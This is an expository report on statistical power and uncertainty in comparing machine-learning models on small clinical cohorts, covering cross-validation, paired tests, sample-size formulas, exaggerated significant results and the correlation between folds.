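# Statistical power when machine-learning models are compared on small clinical cohorts with few cross-validation folds

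## How models are compared on a small clinical cohort

Medical researchers use machine learning to predict facts about patients, such as whether they have a disease, from scans, blood values, voice recordings and similar data. A computer takes data from people whose diagnoses doctors already know and adjusts a rule, called a model, until its output matches those diagnoses reasonably well. Research teams rarely know in advance which type of model, from logistic regression to deep neural networks, will work best on their patients, so they often build several and compare them. One model can come out ahead just because of which patients joined the study, so the comparison needs statistics. The statistical power of the comparison is the probability that it detects a difference that really exists.

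Biomedical studies often compare machine-learning models. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, searched high-impact journals for studies that used cross-validation, which means testing models in turn on different parts of the same data. They found 1,875 studies from a five-year period that compared how well models performed. In 1,008 of these, they could find no clear statistical test or confidence interval behind the comparison. A comparison can also use one algorithm with different kinds of data. In their hypothetical example, an algorithm predicts the progression of dementia first from blood and then from MRI scans, and a better score for MRI would suggest that the scans carry more information about the disease.

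### Eighty participants, six models

In a hypothetical study, the cohort (the participants whose data the study uses) has 80 people, 40 of whom have the disease. The researchers want to compare six models, which makes 15 pairs. For each pair, 16 participants (20%) are discordant, meaning that only one of the two models classifies them correctly.

The unit of analysis here is the participant, however many recordings or images each one supplies. In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) give the example of 600 segments of brain-wave recording from 30 people, which is a sample of 30 for a claim about new patients. In their constructed data, a model reached 97.0% accuracy when segments from the same person could appear in both the training and test sets, and 71.0% when each person's segments were all kept in one set.

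The clinical literature most often uses two measures, accuracy and AUC. Accuracy is the share of participants whom a model classifies correctly, so 12 right out of 16 is 75%. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) applies to models that give each person a numerical score, and needs no cut-off between "ill" and "healthy". It is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. Eight people with the disease and eight without make 64 such pairs, and if the person with the disease scores higher in 48 of them, the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. In this report, one point means one percentage point of accuracy or 0.01 of AUC.

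### Cross-validation, plain and nested

A model has already adapted to the people it was trained on, so its score on them is a poor guide to how it will perform on new people. The simplest remedy is to hold out some participants for testing, but in a cohort of 80, a small test group gives a very coarse score and a large one leaves too few people for training. *Multivariate techniques enable a biochemical classification of children with autism spectrum disorder* (2018) gives this reason for preferring cross-validation in early biomarker studies, which often have fewer than 100 participants per group.

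In K-fold cross-validation, the researchers divide the cohort at random into K parts, called folds, usually with the same mix of ill and healthy people in each. With K = 5, each fold of the invented cohort holds 16 people, eight of them ill. The researchers set the first fold aside, train a model on the other 64 participants and test it on the 16. They repeat this with a new model for each of the other folds, so every participant receives one prediction, from a model trained without that person's data.

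All six models go through the same five divisions, so the scores of any two come in pairs. These are invented results for two of them:

| Fold | Model A, correct of 16 | Model B, correct of 16 | Fold difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 12 | +6.25 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 3 | 14 | 12 | +12.5 |
| 4 | 11 | 12 | −6.25 |
| 5 | 13 | 11 | +12.5 |
| All | 63 of 80 (78.75%) | 59 of 80 (73.75%) | mean +5.0 |

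The fold difference is one model's score minus the other's on the same fold. It varies a lot between folds because each participant in a fold of 16 is worth 6.25 points. Model A's five-point lead comes from a net difference of four participants. Of the 16 discordant participants, Model A alone was right about ten and Model B alone about six.

Most models also have settings that researchers must choose, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of blood markers to include. This step is called tuning. If the researchers try many settings and report the best cross-validated score, that score is partly luck, because they used the same test results to choose the setting and to evaluate it. Nested cross-validation avoids this by keeping the test data out of tuning. The five folds already described become the outer folds. Within each training set of 64 people, the researchers run a second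 cross-validation, for instance with four inner folds of 16, so that they train the model with each candidate setting on 48 people and test it on the other 16. They pick the setting with the best average inner score, retrain the model with it on all 64, and only then test once on the outer fold. With 20 candidate settings, each outer fold takes 80 inner fits and one refit, which makes 405 fits in total for each of the six models.

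Every step that learns from data, including selecting variables and filling in missing values, has to use only the training part. Baygin and colleagues demonstrate this with a constructed dataset of 60 random labels and pure-noise variables, on which no model can do better than chance. Accuracy was 93.3% when the variables were selected on the whole dataset before the split, but 51.7% when they were selected afresh inside each training part.

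A clinical study with this design is *Radiomics- and Clinical Feature-Driven Prediction of Volumetric Response in Skull-Base Meningioma* (2026), on how brain tumours respond to radiosurgery. Its researchers had no external cohort, so they used five outer folds with five inner folds in each, and confined variable selection and the rebalancing of the classes to the inner loop. They describe the result as approximating external validation. That seems generous, since the outer folds contain only people from the same cohort and cannot reveal how a model would fare in a different population. (The term itself is ambiguous: Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, use "nested cross-validation" for a method of estimating the variance of a cross-validated score, which has nothing to do with tuning.)

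### Trained models and learning procedures

The question "Which model is better?" can be about two trained classifiers or about the algorithms that produced them. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) uses this distinction to organise nine statistical questions in machine learning. One is which of two existing classifiers, produced by different algorithms from a small dataset, will be more accurate on new cases. Dietterich gives the example of a company that builds a classifier into an instrument for sorting blood cells. Another is which algorithm produces more accurate classifiers when trained on datasets of that size. This matters to the maker of an e-mail program that must keep learning each user's idea of junk mail, because the maker ships the algorithm and never sees the classifiers it will produce.

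In a clinical study, the learning procedure usually includes more than an algorithm. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) defines it as everything that turns training data into a trained model, including tuning, provided that all the data used for tuning come from the training part. Under this definition, if a procedure tends to pick bad settings because its inner folds are noisy, its lower score fairly reflects how it works.

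Outer folds evaluate the procedure for training a model rather than any one trained model. Five outer folds produce five trained versions of Model A, perhaps with different settings, and the average score describes none of them individually. If a hospital later wants a model to use, the researchers train a sixth version on all 80 participants, and that version is untested. Bates and colleagues proved that, for linear regression by ordinary least squares under standard assumptions, the cross-validated error carries no information about the error of the particular trained model once the input variables are fixed. It is a better estimate of the average error of models trained on other samples from the same population. They also show that this holds for other common ways of estimating error, such as a simple data split. Their proof does not cover the flexible classifiers that most clinical studies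 use, but earlier work had observed more generally that cross-validated error is only weakly linked to the error of the particular model.

Researchers who want to choose between two finished models often compare the procedures that produced them instead, and assume that the procedure that performs better also produced the better model. Dietterich describes this as a common approach for small datasets, where no separate test data exist. The approach also assumes that the gap between the procedures changes little between 64 and 80 participants, because the outer folds test procedures trained on 64 people, while the claim is usually about training on 80. This assumption is usually harmless, but a procedure that needs a lot of data may be catching up with a simple one in that range.

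A comparison of procedures has more sources of chance variation. Which people happen to be in the test group affects both questions. A comparison of procedures also depends on which people happen to be in the training group, and with some procedures, such as decision trees, adding or removing a few people can change the resulting model a great deal. Dietterich also lists randomness inside the algorithm, such as the random starting weights of a neural network, and wrong labels in the data.

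### The vocabulary of testing

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption of no difference that the data may or may not contradict. Dietterich's version for two learning procedures is

$$\Pr_{R,x}[\hat f_A(x) = f(x)] = \Pr_{R,x}[\hat f_B(x) = f(x)]$$

where $R$ is a randomly drawn training set of fixed size, $x$ a randomly drawn new participant, $f(x)$ that person's true diagnosis, and $\hat f_A$ and $\hat f_B$ the models that the two procedures produce from $R$. In words, both procedures are equally likely to be right about a new patient, averaged over all the cohorts they might have learned from.

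The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis holds. For the table above, the paired t-test divides the mean fold difference, 5.0 points, by its estimated standard error, 3.6 points, giving p = 0.24. Two equally good procedures would therefore produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, in about a quarter of studies. This p-value is probably too favourable to Model A, because the test assumes that the five fold differences are independent, but they are not, since the training sets overlap.

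Researchers fix a significance level in advance, usually 0.05, and reject the null hypothesis if the p-value is below it. With p = 0.24, they do not reject it, and the result is called a non-rejection.

A test's false-positive rate is how often it rejects the null hypothesis when two models perform equally well. Zeng and colleagues measured this rate by making two copies of a dataset, scrambling the same share of labels at random in each, and training the same algorithm on both. The resulting models differ, but neither has an advantage on average, so a sound test at a significance level of 0.05 should reject in no more than about 5% of such trials.

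Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when a difference of a stated size exists. Suppose Model A's procedure is five points better, and a thousand teams each recruit their own 80 participants and run the same test. If 200 teams reject the null hypothesis, the power is 20%, and the other 800 have missed a real difference. Power depends on the size of the difference, so the same test on the same cohort might have 20% power to detect a difference of five points and far more to detect one of twenty.

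A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true difference. A 95% interval comes from a method that would produce intervals containing the true difference in 95% of repeated studies, if its assumptions hold. The interval for the difference between Models A and B is about −5 to +15 points under the t-test's assumptions, which is again probably too narrow.

### Why cohorts stay small and differences modest

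Cohorts of this size are common. Among the shared datasets reviewed in *Metabolomic datasets in COVID-19 research* (2026), 70% had 150 participants or fewer, and the most common size was 51 to 100, even though COVID-19 patients were plentiful. *Computational predictive processing models of consciousness* (2026) reports that 16 of 30 studies had fewer than 50 patients. *Applications of machine learning for computer-aided diagnosis of Parkinson's disease* (2025) lists more than 40 studies with fewer than 50 subjects and eight with more than 500.

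Some of the reasons cohorts are small lie outside a research team's control. Huntington's disease and the inherited forms of dementia and motor neurone disease have few patients, as *Neurofilament Light Chain (NfL) in Neurodegenerative Diseases* (2026) points out, and detailed molecular measurements are expensive for each patient. Labels can be expensive too. *An integrated approach for rare disease detection and classification* (2025), which worked with Spanish paediatric reports, needed annotators with deep knowledge of the subject and so could not use cheap crowdsourcing. Cohorts are smaller still when measurements require a biopsy, a spinal tap or a stay in intensive care, since few people undergo these for the sake of a study. *Using weak signals to predict spontaneous breathing trial success* (2025) planned to use the records of about 500 intensive care patients but ended with 232,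 mainly because the older records had too many gaps. A team also cannot easily look up how many participants it needs, because no established method of calculating sample size exists for machine-learning models, according to *Sample size calculation for training ensemble machine learning models on health data* (2026).

As a rule of thumb, competing models tend to differ by only about two to ten points of accuracy or AUC. A typical improvement falls in the middle of this range. For example, in slides on health data, Varoquaux (2024) describes deep learning raising the accuracy of information extraction from clinical notes from 0.70 to 0.75. In the cohort of 80, a gap of 2.5 points means that the 16 discordant participants split nine to seven, and a gap of ten points means that they split twelve to four. A gap smaller than 2.5 points amounts to a single participant. Much larger gaps do occur,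 but they often mean that one of the models has failed outright or that test data have leaked into training.

### Three possible outcomes

A comparison can end in three ways, and the confidence interval shows most easily which one has occurred. If the whole interval lies on one side of zero, say from +1 to +9 points, the study has shown a difference. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of difference, the gap between two methods on one particular test collection and the gap in general. A result about these 80 people is of little use to a doctor unless it also holds for other patients.

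A study has shown that two models are equivalent if the whole confidence interval for the difference between them lies within a range that the researchers decided beforehand was too small to matter. With a margin of three points either way, an interval from −2 to +2 would qualify. Showing equivalence requires a test designed for that purpose, because a high p-value in an ordinary significance test does not show it.

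If the interval includes zero and also extends beyond the margin, the study has shown neither a difference between the models nor their equivalence. For Models A and B, the interval runs from −5 to +15 points, so Model A could be much better than Model B, about as good, or somewhat worse.

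## How much uncertainty fewer than a hundred participants leave

The interval for Models A and B ran from −5 to +15 points mainly because the cohort had only 80 people. The same models would score somewhat differently on another 80 patients from the same clinic, and the standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation. A research team can estimate the standard error before recruiting anyone, using the planned number of participants and a guess at how often the models will be right.

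### One model's score

Take a single model that would classify 75% of all patients correctly. Testing it on a new patient is like tossing a coin that lands heads three times in four, and for $n$ patients the standard error of an accuracy $p$ is

$$\mathrm{SE}(p)=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a model with 75% accuracy, the standard error in a fold of 16 participants is 10.8 percentage points, so getting 10 right in one fold and 14 in the next is ordinary chance variation. For all 80 participants, the standard error is 4.8 points, and the 95% interval (1.96 standard errors each way) is 75% ± 9.5 points. Halving that margin would take four times as many participants, or 320.

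The AUC is about as uncertain. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave a formula for the standard error of an AUC of $\theta$, measured on $n_1$ people with the disease and $n_0$ without:

$$\mathrm{SE}(\theta)=\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)+(n_1-1)(Q_1-\theta^2)+(n_0-1)(Q_2-\theta^2)}{n_1 n_0}}$$

Here $Q_1$ is the probability that two randomly chosen people with the disease both score higher than one healthy person, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one person with the disease scores higher than two healthy people. Both depend on the distribution of scores, but Hanley and McNeil found that its shape makes little difference, and that $Q_1=\theta/(2-\theta)$ and $Q_2=2\theta^2/(1+\theta)$ give slightly conservative standard errors. One of their examples has the same make-up as the invented cohort, with 40 cases and 40 controls.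 At an AUC of 0.85, the standard error is 4.37 points, so the 95% interval is about ±8.6 points. At an AUC of 0.75, the same formula gives a standard error of 5.5 points and an interval of ±10.7 points.

Forty cases and 40 controls make 1,600 pairs, but these give only about as much precision as 67 independent pairs. Each person belongs to 40 pairs, so one patient with an odd score can affect many of them at once. If all 1,600 were independent, the standard error at an AUC of 0.85 would be only 0.9 points. Within a single fold of eight cases and eight controls, one participant can move the AUC by as much as 12.5 points.

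Grolleau, Tibshirani and Chen (2025) report in *powerROC* that a common rule of thumb for estimating an AUC precisely is to have at least 100 people with the outcome and 100 without. They consider such rules too crude and recommend choosing a sample size that makes the 95% interval no wider than 0.10. For a balanced cohort and an AUC of 0.75, that takes about 180 people in each group, compared with 40 in the invented cohort.

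### The difference between two models

Two models tested on the same people do not need two separate intervals. What matters is the standard error of their difference, which is usually smaller than the two individual errors would suggest. For the moment, treat both trained models as fixed, so that chance enters only through the choice of the 80 people who test them. (The versions trained in different outer folds also share training data, which requires a further correction.)

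Give each participant a value $D$: +1 if only Model A is right, −1 if only Model B is right, and 0 if both are right or both wrong. The average of $D$ over all patients is the true difference in accuracy, $\delta$. The square of $D$ is 1 for discordant participants and 0 for everyone else, so its average is the discordant share, $\psi$. A variance is the average of the square minus the square of the average, so

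$$\mathrm{Var}(D)=\psi-\delta^2, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\hat\delta)=\sqrt{\frac{\psi-\delta^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat\delta$ is the difference that the study observes. If Model A is truly five points better and the models disagree on 20% of participants, the standard error is $\sqrt{(0.20-0.0025)/80}$, or 5.0 points. It is as large as the difference itself.

If the researchers had tested each model on a separate group of 80 people, with true accuracies of 80% and 75%, the standard error of the difference would have been 6.6 points. Pairing reduces this error because the models tend to fail on the same patients. Someone with an unusual form of the disease, whom both models misclassify, lowers both scores equally and leaves the difference unchanged. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, writes the variance of the difference as the sum of the two scores' variances minus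 twice their covariance. Shared errors increase the covariance and so reduce the variance of the difference.

How much pairing helps therefore depends on the discordant share. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives limits on this share for two diagnostic tests used on the same patients. For accuracies of 80% and 75%, the limits are 5% and 35%. At 5%, Model A is right about every patient Model B gets right, and the standard error is 2.4 points. At 35%, the two models' errors are unrelated and pairing gains nothing. Models trained on the same data usually fall somewhere between. Across 40 comparisons of language models that answered the same questions, Kotawala found that pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15. In the invented cohort, the corresponding factor is about 1.8.

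Correlation between the two models' results also reduces the standard error of a difference in AUC, and *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) showed how to account for it when both AUCs come from the same patients. With AUCs of 0.80 and 0.75 in the cohort of 80, the standard error of the difference is 5.2 points if the correlation is 0.5 and 4.1 points if it is 0.7. Switching from accuracy to AUC is therefore unlikely to give a comparison of this size adequate power.

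### How many participants a stated difference needs

A two-sided test at the 0.05 level rejects the null hypothesis when the observed difference is more than about 1.96 standard errors from zero. The power is therefore approximately

$$\text{power}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{|\delta|}{\mathrm{SE}(\hat\delta)}-1.96\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. With a true difference of five points and a standard error of five points, the power is about 17%. Five teams out of six that ran this study would miss the difference. A ten-point difference has a power of about 54%, little better than a coin toss.

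The table gives the power for other cohort sizes, with 20% of participants discordant throughout.

| Participants | Standard error of a 5-point difference | Power, 2.5 points | Power, 5 points | Power, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.0 points | 6% | 11% | 31% |
| 80 | 5.0 points | 8% | 17% | 54% |
| 150 | 3.6 points | 11% | 28% | 80% |
| 300 | 2.6 points | 16% | 50% | 98% |
| 600 | 1.8 points | 28% | 79% | over 99% |

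Even these figures are somewhat optimistic. They rely on a bell-curve approximation, and in small samples researchers often prefer a more cautious exact test. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 paired observations, the exact test had about three percentage points less power than the approximate tests. With 80 participants and a true five-point difference, the exact test has about 11% power.

Researchers usually plan for 80% power. The standard formula for the number of participants comes from Connor (1987), and *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) uses its one-sided form to plan tests of a new model against the one already in use. The two-sided form is

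$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{\psi}+0.84\sqrt{\psi-\delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

The formula gives about 2,510 participants for a difference of 2.5 points, 626 for five points and 155 for ten. With 80 participants, power reaches 80% only for differences of about 14 points or more. Much smaller cohorts can be enough when the difference is very large. In an example in code published by Zarathu, 23 participants are enough when only the first method is right in 45% of cases and only the second is right in 5%.

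The discordant share matters almost as much as the difference. To detect a five-point difference, a study needs 312 participants if the models disagree on 10% of people and 1,097 if they disagree on 35%. Few studies report this share, though any team that keeps its models' individual predictions can count it. The test of 600 cases in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* could detect a difference of 1.7 points if the discordant share was 5%, or 3.4 points if it was 20%, at a looser significance level than usual. The researchers had not recorded the share, so they could not say where in that range their comparisons fell.

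A pilot study can supply the accuracy difference and discordance rate needed to calculate a sample size, but a small pilot estimates them poorly. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models in Emergency Intensive Care Unit* reports a 30-case pilot for a planned comparison of four language models on diagnoses. The best specialised model was right in 72% of cases and the best general-purpose one in 54%. From this 18-point difference, with 11 of the 30 cases discordant and an allowance for six comparisons, the researchers calculated that they needed at least 156 cases. However, the pilot figures are inconsistent. The specialised model alone was right in seven cases and the general-purpose model alone in four, a difference of three cases in 30, or ten points. With a ten-point difference, Connor's formula gives about 440 cases.

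### Why significant differences are exaggerated

When power is low, the differences that reach significance also overestimate the true difference. In the cohort of 80, the exact test uses only the 16 discordant participants and calculates the probability that 16 fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly as they did. A split of 12 to 4 gives p = 0.077, which is not significant, while 13 to 3 gives p = 0.021. To reach significance, Model A must therefore be right about at least ten more participants than Model B, an observed difference of at least 12.5 points.

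If the true difference is five points, every significant result in Model A's favour overstates it by a factor of at least 2.5. The average factor among significant results is about 2.7. This happens even when the statistics are done correctly, because an accurate estimate of five points is too small to be significant. The studies that find a significant advantage for Model A are those whose sample of patients happened to exaggerate it.

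The threshold changes with the number of discordant participants, but it is never small. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), which compares ways of making AI agents more reliable, notes that an exact test needs at least six discordant cases, all favoring the same method, to reach significance. With the paper's 60 tasks, the smallest difference that could be significant is therefore ten percentage points. With 80 participants it is 7.5 points, so a five-point difference could not reach significance even if the study measured it correctly.

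Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, called this exaggeration a type M error, for magnitude. Their exaggeration ratio is the average size of a significant estimate, regardless of sign, divided by the true effect. The ratio is only 1.12 at 80% power, but it starts to become a problem below 50% power. A true difference of five points equals one standard error, which gives 17% power and a ratio of about 2.5. They also define a type S error, a significant result with the wrong sign. At five points, fewer than one significant result in 100 would have the wrong sign. At a true difference of 2.5 points, about one in 11 would favour the worse model, and the average exaggeration would be nearly fivefold.

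Even in a large sample, a significant estimate can be much too large or have the wrong sign if the true effect is small enough. Gelman and Carlin's main example is a study of 2,972 people, which reported that very attractive parents were eight percentage points more likely to have a girl as their first child (p = 0.015). Earlier research suggested that any true difference would be well under one point. Even if it were a full point, a significant estimate from such a study would be about eight times too large on average and would have the wrong sign 19% of the time. They advise taking the assumed effect from outside evidence, because an estimate from the study itself or from a small pilot is likely to be inflated too.

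Choosing the best of several models also inflates differences, even without a significance test. Suppose all six models in the invented study are equally good and each pair disagrees on 20% of participants. The best would still score about nine points above the worst on average. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, demonstrated the effect on brain scans. He reversed the labels in every second recording session, so no method should have done better than 50%, and then tried almost 50 combinations of standard models and settings. Accuracies ranged from 44% to 52% with all 12 sessions, but the best reached 71% with only four.

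Published results are consistent with such luck influencing what researchers publish. Varoquaux combined several reviews of brain-imaging studies and found that larger studies tended to report lower accuracy. Selective publication is a plausible reason, but large studies also recruit more varied patients, who may be harder to classify.

### Variation from training

All the calculations so far treat the trained models as fixed. A comparison of learning procedures also has to allow for chance differences in the training data. Eve and colleagues express the variance of a test score as the sum of the noise from testing on few people and the variation in quality between models trained on different samples. If the variation from training had a standard deviation of three points in the cohort of 80, the standard error of the difference would rise from 5.0 to 5.8 points, and the power to detect a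 five-point difference would fall from 17% to about 14%.

Random seeds, the numbers that set an algorithm's internal randomness, add to the part of the uncertainty that comes from training. Many researchers train a network several times on the same split and average the scores. Eve and colleagues show that this averages out the variation from the seed but not the variation from which patients were in the test group. A procedure without any randomness gives the same score on every run. A narrow spread across seeds is therefore poor evidence that a difference would hold for other patients, although papers often show that spread as the error bar.

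In *Is K-fold Cross Validation the Best Model Selection Method for Machine Learning?*, Gorriz, Martin Clemente and colleagues (2024) simulated laboratories that each recruited their own 20 participants. Some obtained accuracies above 95% and others around 85%, although the true accuracy was about 90%. When the laboratories instead shared one dataset and differed only in how they divided it into folds, their results varied less but clustered around the wrong value, because they all used the same unrepresentative sample. Agreement between repeated divisions of one dataset can therefore give false confidence.

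In 2017, Varoquaux simulated a classifier with a true accuracy of 75% and compared its cross-validated accuracy with its accuracy on 10,000 new cases. He combined the simulation with results from real brain scans to give rough error margins of ±15 percentage points for 30 samples, ±10 for 100, ±6 for 300 and ±3 for 1,000. These margins cover the middle 90% of errors, so 95% intervals would be wider. Binomial sampling noise alone would give ±7 points for 100 samples, which he called a best case because it leaves out the variability from training and any correlation between samples. The 642 studies whose sizes he collected had a median of 89 samples.

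He also looked at a public competition to diagnose schizophrenia from brain scans, with 30 people in one test set and 28 in another. The same entry's scores on the two sets often differed by about 15 points, in either direction. All these margins are for a single model's accuracy. When two models are tested on the same people, part of the error cancels, as in the paired formula above, but the rest is still large compared with the usual gaps of two to ten points between models.

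### Why more recordings do not mean more participants

Many clinical datasets have far more recordings than people. In *Participant-Aware Model Validation for Repeated-Measures Data*, Karbalaie, Abtahi and Häger (2026) used 623 hop trials from only 72 people to predict fear of reinjury after knee surgery. One of their ten classifiers had an accuracy of 0.91 when the same person's trials appeared in both the training and test sets, but 0.66 when each person was held out in turn.

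Holding out whole people removes the leakage, but researchers can still understate the uncertainty by using the 623 trials as $n$. For an accuracy of 66%, that gives a 95% interval of ±3.7 points, compared with ±10.9 points when each of the 72 people counts as one prediction. The label, fear of reinjury, is the same for all of a person's trials. If someone's movement misleads the model, it will probably misclassify most of that person's trials, so the later ones add little information about how it would do on other patients.

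The design effect expresses this as a number. For $m$ recordings per person, with a correlation of $r$ between the results from the same person, it is

$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)r$$

and dividing the total number of recordings by it gives the equivalent number of independent ones. Suppose that each of the 80 participants supplies ten recordings and that $r$ is 0.8. The design effect is 8.2, so the 800 recordings are worth about 98 independent ones. Further recordings from the same people could never raise this above 100. With a weaker correlation of 0.5 the ceiling would be 160, so repeated recordings do make each person's result more reliable, but only new participants show how much patients differ.

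Treating the 800 recordings as independent gives a standard error of 1.6 points for the difference between two models, so an observed five-point gap would look convincing (p ≈ 0.0015). With $r$ = 0.8 for the differences, the real standard error is about 4.5 points, and a test that assumes independence would declare two equally good models different in about 49% of studies instead of 5%.

Even a weak correlation within groups can greatly increase the sample size needed when the groups are large. Kotawala compared ten language models on 12,032 exam questions, grouped into 14 subjects with an average of about 859 questions each. For one pair of models, the correlation within subjects was only 0.036, but accounting for it raised the number of questions needed to detect the difference from 432 to 13,621. Clinical recordings form smaller groups but usually have much stronger correlations, since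 images or voice samples from one patient resemble each other far more than exam questions on the same subject do.

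## Why outer folds are not independent observations

Fold differences raise the same problem as repeated recordings because a research team can produce more of them without recruiting another patient. The paired t-test on Models A and B treated the five fold differences as independent, but their random errors tend to be in the same direction.

### Where the dependence comes from

The model for fold 1 is trained on folds 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the model for fold 2 on folds 1, 3, 4 and 5. These training sets share three of their four folds, or 48 of 64 participants, and any other two training sets overlap just as much. Suppose the cohort happens to include a few patients with unusually clear signs of the disease, and Model A's procedure learns a good rule from them while Model B's does not. Each of these patients is in four of the five training sets, so their presence in the cohort improves Model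 A's results in most folds at once.

In five-fold cross-validation, each participant is a test case in one fold and a training case in the other four. A wrongly recorded diagnosis may therefore count as an error in one fold and distort training in the others. With two folds, the training sets do not overlap, but some dependence remains because each half of the cohort trains the model tested on the other half.

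Using more folds makes the training sets more alike. With ten folds, two training sets of 72 people share 64. In leave-one-out cross-validation, where each participant is a fold, two training sets of 79 share 78. Baygin and colleagues simulated 100 cohorts of 80 people, 40 in each class, and scored two types of model on each cohort. The accuracy of a simple linear classifier had a standard deviation across cohorts of 6.0 percentage points with ten folds and 5.5 points with leave-one-out, which takes eight times as many model fits. For a decision tree, which is less stable, the figures were 7.5 and 8.8 points. If the 80 predictions had been independent, the standard deviation from the binomial formula would be about 4.8 points for the linear classifier and 5.3 for the tree.

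### The variance of a mean of correlated differences

Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single fold difference over many imagined studies, and $\rho$ the correlation between any two fold differences from the same study. The mean of $K$ fold differences, $\bar D$, then has the variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar D)=\frac{\sigma^2}{K}\bigl[1+(K-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect again, with folds in place of recordings. With five folds and a correlation of 0.2, it equals 1.8, so the five differences carry about as much information as 2.8 independent ones.

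The naive paired t-test leaves this factor out. It also estimates $\sigma^2$ from the spread of the fold differences around their mean, and this sample variance, $S^2$, is too small on average:

$$\mathrm{E}[S^2]=\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

The reason is that anything the folds have in common moves all of them together. If some peculiarity of the cohort adds four points to every fold difference, the mean rises by four points and the spread stays exactly the same. Combining the two formulas gives the variance of the mean in terms of the spread that researchers can observe:

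$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar D)=\mathrm{E}[S^2]\left(\frac{1}{K}+\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\right)$$

The naive test uses only the $1/K$ term. For five folds and a correlation of 0.2, the full factor is 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45, so the naive variance is less than half the correct value.

### Why one run cannot reveal the correlation

A single cross-validation run does not contain enough information to estimate the $\rho$ needed in the formula. Zeng and colleagues explain that the fold differences supply two useful numbers, their mean and their sample variance, but there are three unknowns: the true difference, the true variance and the correlation.

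Across the five folds, the difference between Models A and B had a mean of 5.0 points and a standard deviation of 8.1 points. Each row of the table is compatible with these numbers.

| Correlation between folds | True standard deviation of a fold difference | Standard error of the mean | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1 points | 3.6 points | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 8.6 points | 4.5 points | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 9.1 points | 5.5 points | 0.41 |
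| 0.5 | 11.5 points | 8.9 points | 0.61 |

The five differences are equally consistent with every row, because a large variance with a high correlation produces the same spread as a smaller variance with no correlation.

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimator of the variance of K-fold cross-validation is unbiased under every possible distribution of the data. An estimator is unbiased if it is right on average over many studies.

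The variance of the mean fold difference is hard to estimate because the true difference $\mu$ is unknown. If each of the $K$ fold differences has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, the variance of their mean is $\frac{1}{K}\sigma^2+\frac{K-1}{K}\rho\sigma^2$. The square of one fold difference averages $\sigma^2+\mu^2$, and the product of two different ones averages $\rho\sigma^2+\mu^2$, so an estimator has to combine squares and products with weights $1/K$ and $(K-1)/K$. These weights add up to 1, so the result is too high by $\mu^2$ on average. Researchers can't subtract $\mu^2$ because $\mu$ is what they are trying to find out. Using the observed mean $\bar D$ instead doesn't work, because the weighted combination equals $\bar D^2$ and subtracting $\bar D^2$ leaves zero.

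Bengio and Grandvalet needed three numbers to describe how the errors on individual cases vary together: the variance of one error, the covariance of two errors in the same fold, and the covariance of two errors in different folds. Zeng and colleagues point out that fold differences from repeated cross-validation have the same structure, with runs in place of folds, so the result applies there too.

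Despite the theorem, a variance estimator can still be useful if it is nearly right for one type of data or if it is conservative. Researchers can also change the design so that it yields some independent results, as Zeng and colleagues do with a split-half test, or assume a value for the correlation.

### The corrected resampled t-test

Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, chose to assume a value. They set the correlation equal to the share of the data that goes into the test set:

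$$\rho=\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{test}}+n_{\text{train}}}$$

The method was developed for a form of cross-validation that draws each split at random, so the same person can appear in several test sets. Two random test sets of 16 from a cohort of 80 share 3.2 people on average, a fifth of each set. If shared test participants were the only source of correlation between the results from the two sets, the correlation would be about 0.2.

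With this value, $\rho/(1-\rho)$ simplifies to $n_{\text{test}}/n_{\text{train}}$, and the test statistic becomes

$$t=\frac{\bar D}{\sqrt{\left(\dfrac{1}{J}+\dfrac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right)S^2}}$$

where $J$ is the number of fold differences. Researchers compare it with a t-distribution with $J-1$ degrees of freedom. For a single run, $J$ equals $K$, so the only change from the naive test is that $1/K$ becomes $1/K+n_{\text{test}}/n_{\text{train}}$.

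With five folds of 16, the factor rises from 0.20 to 0.45, which increases the standard error by half. For Models A and B, $t$ therefore falls by a third, from 1.37 to 0.91, and the p-value rises from 0.24 to 0.41. The 95% interval widens from between −5 and +15 points to between −10 and +20.

In ordinary K-fold cross-validation, the test folds never overlap, so the original reasoning behind the corrected test does not carry over directly. The correlation it assumes has to approximate the effect of shared training data, and it may be wrong. Zeng and colleagues note that the true correlation probably depends on how the algorithms interact with the dataset. If the true correlation is higher than assumed, the test rejects too often when the models are equally good, and if it is lower, the test misses real differences it could have found.

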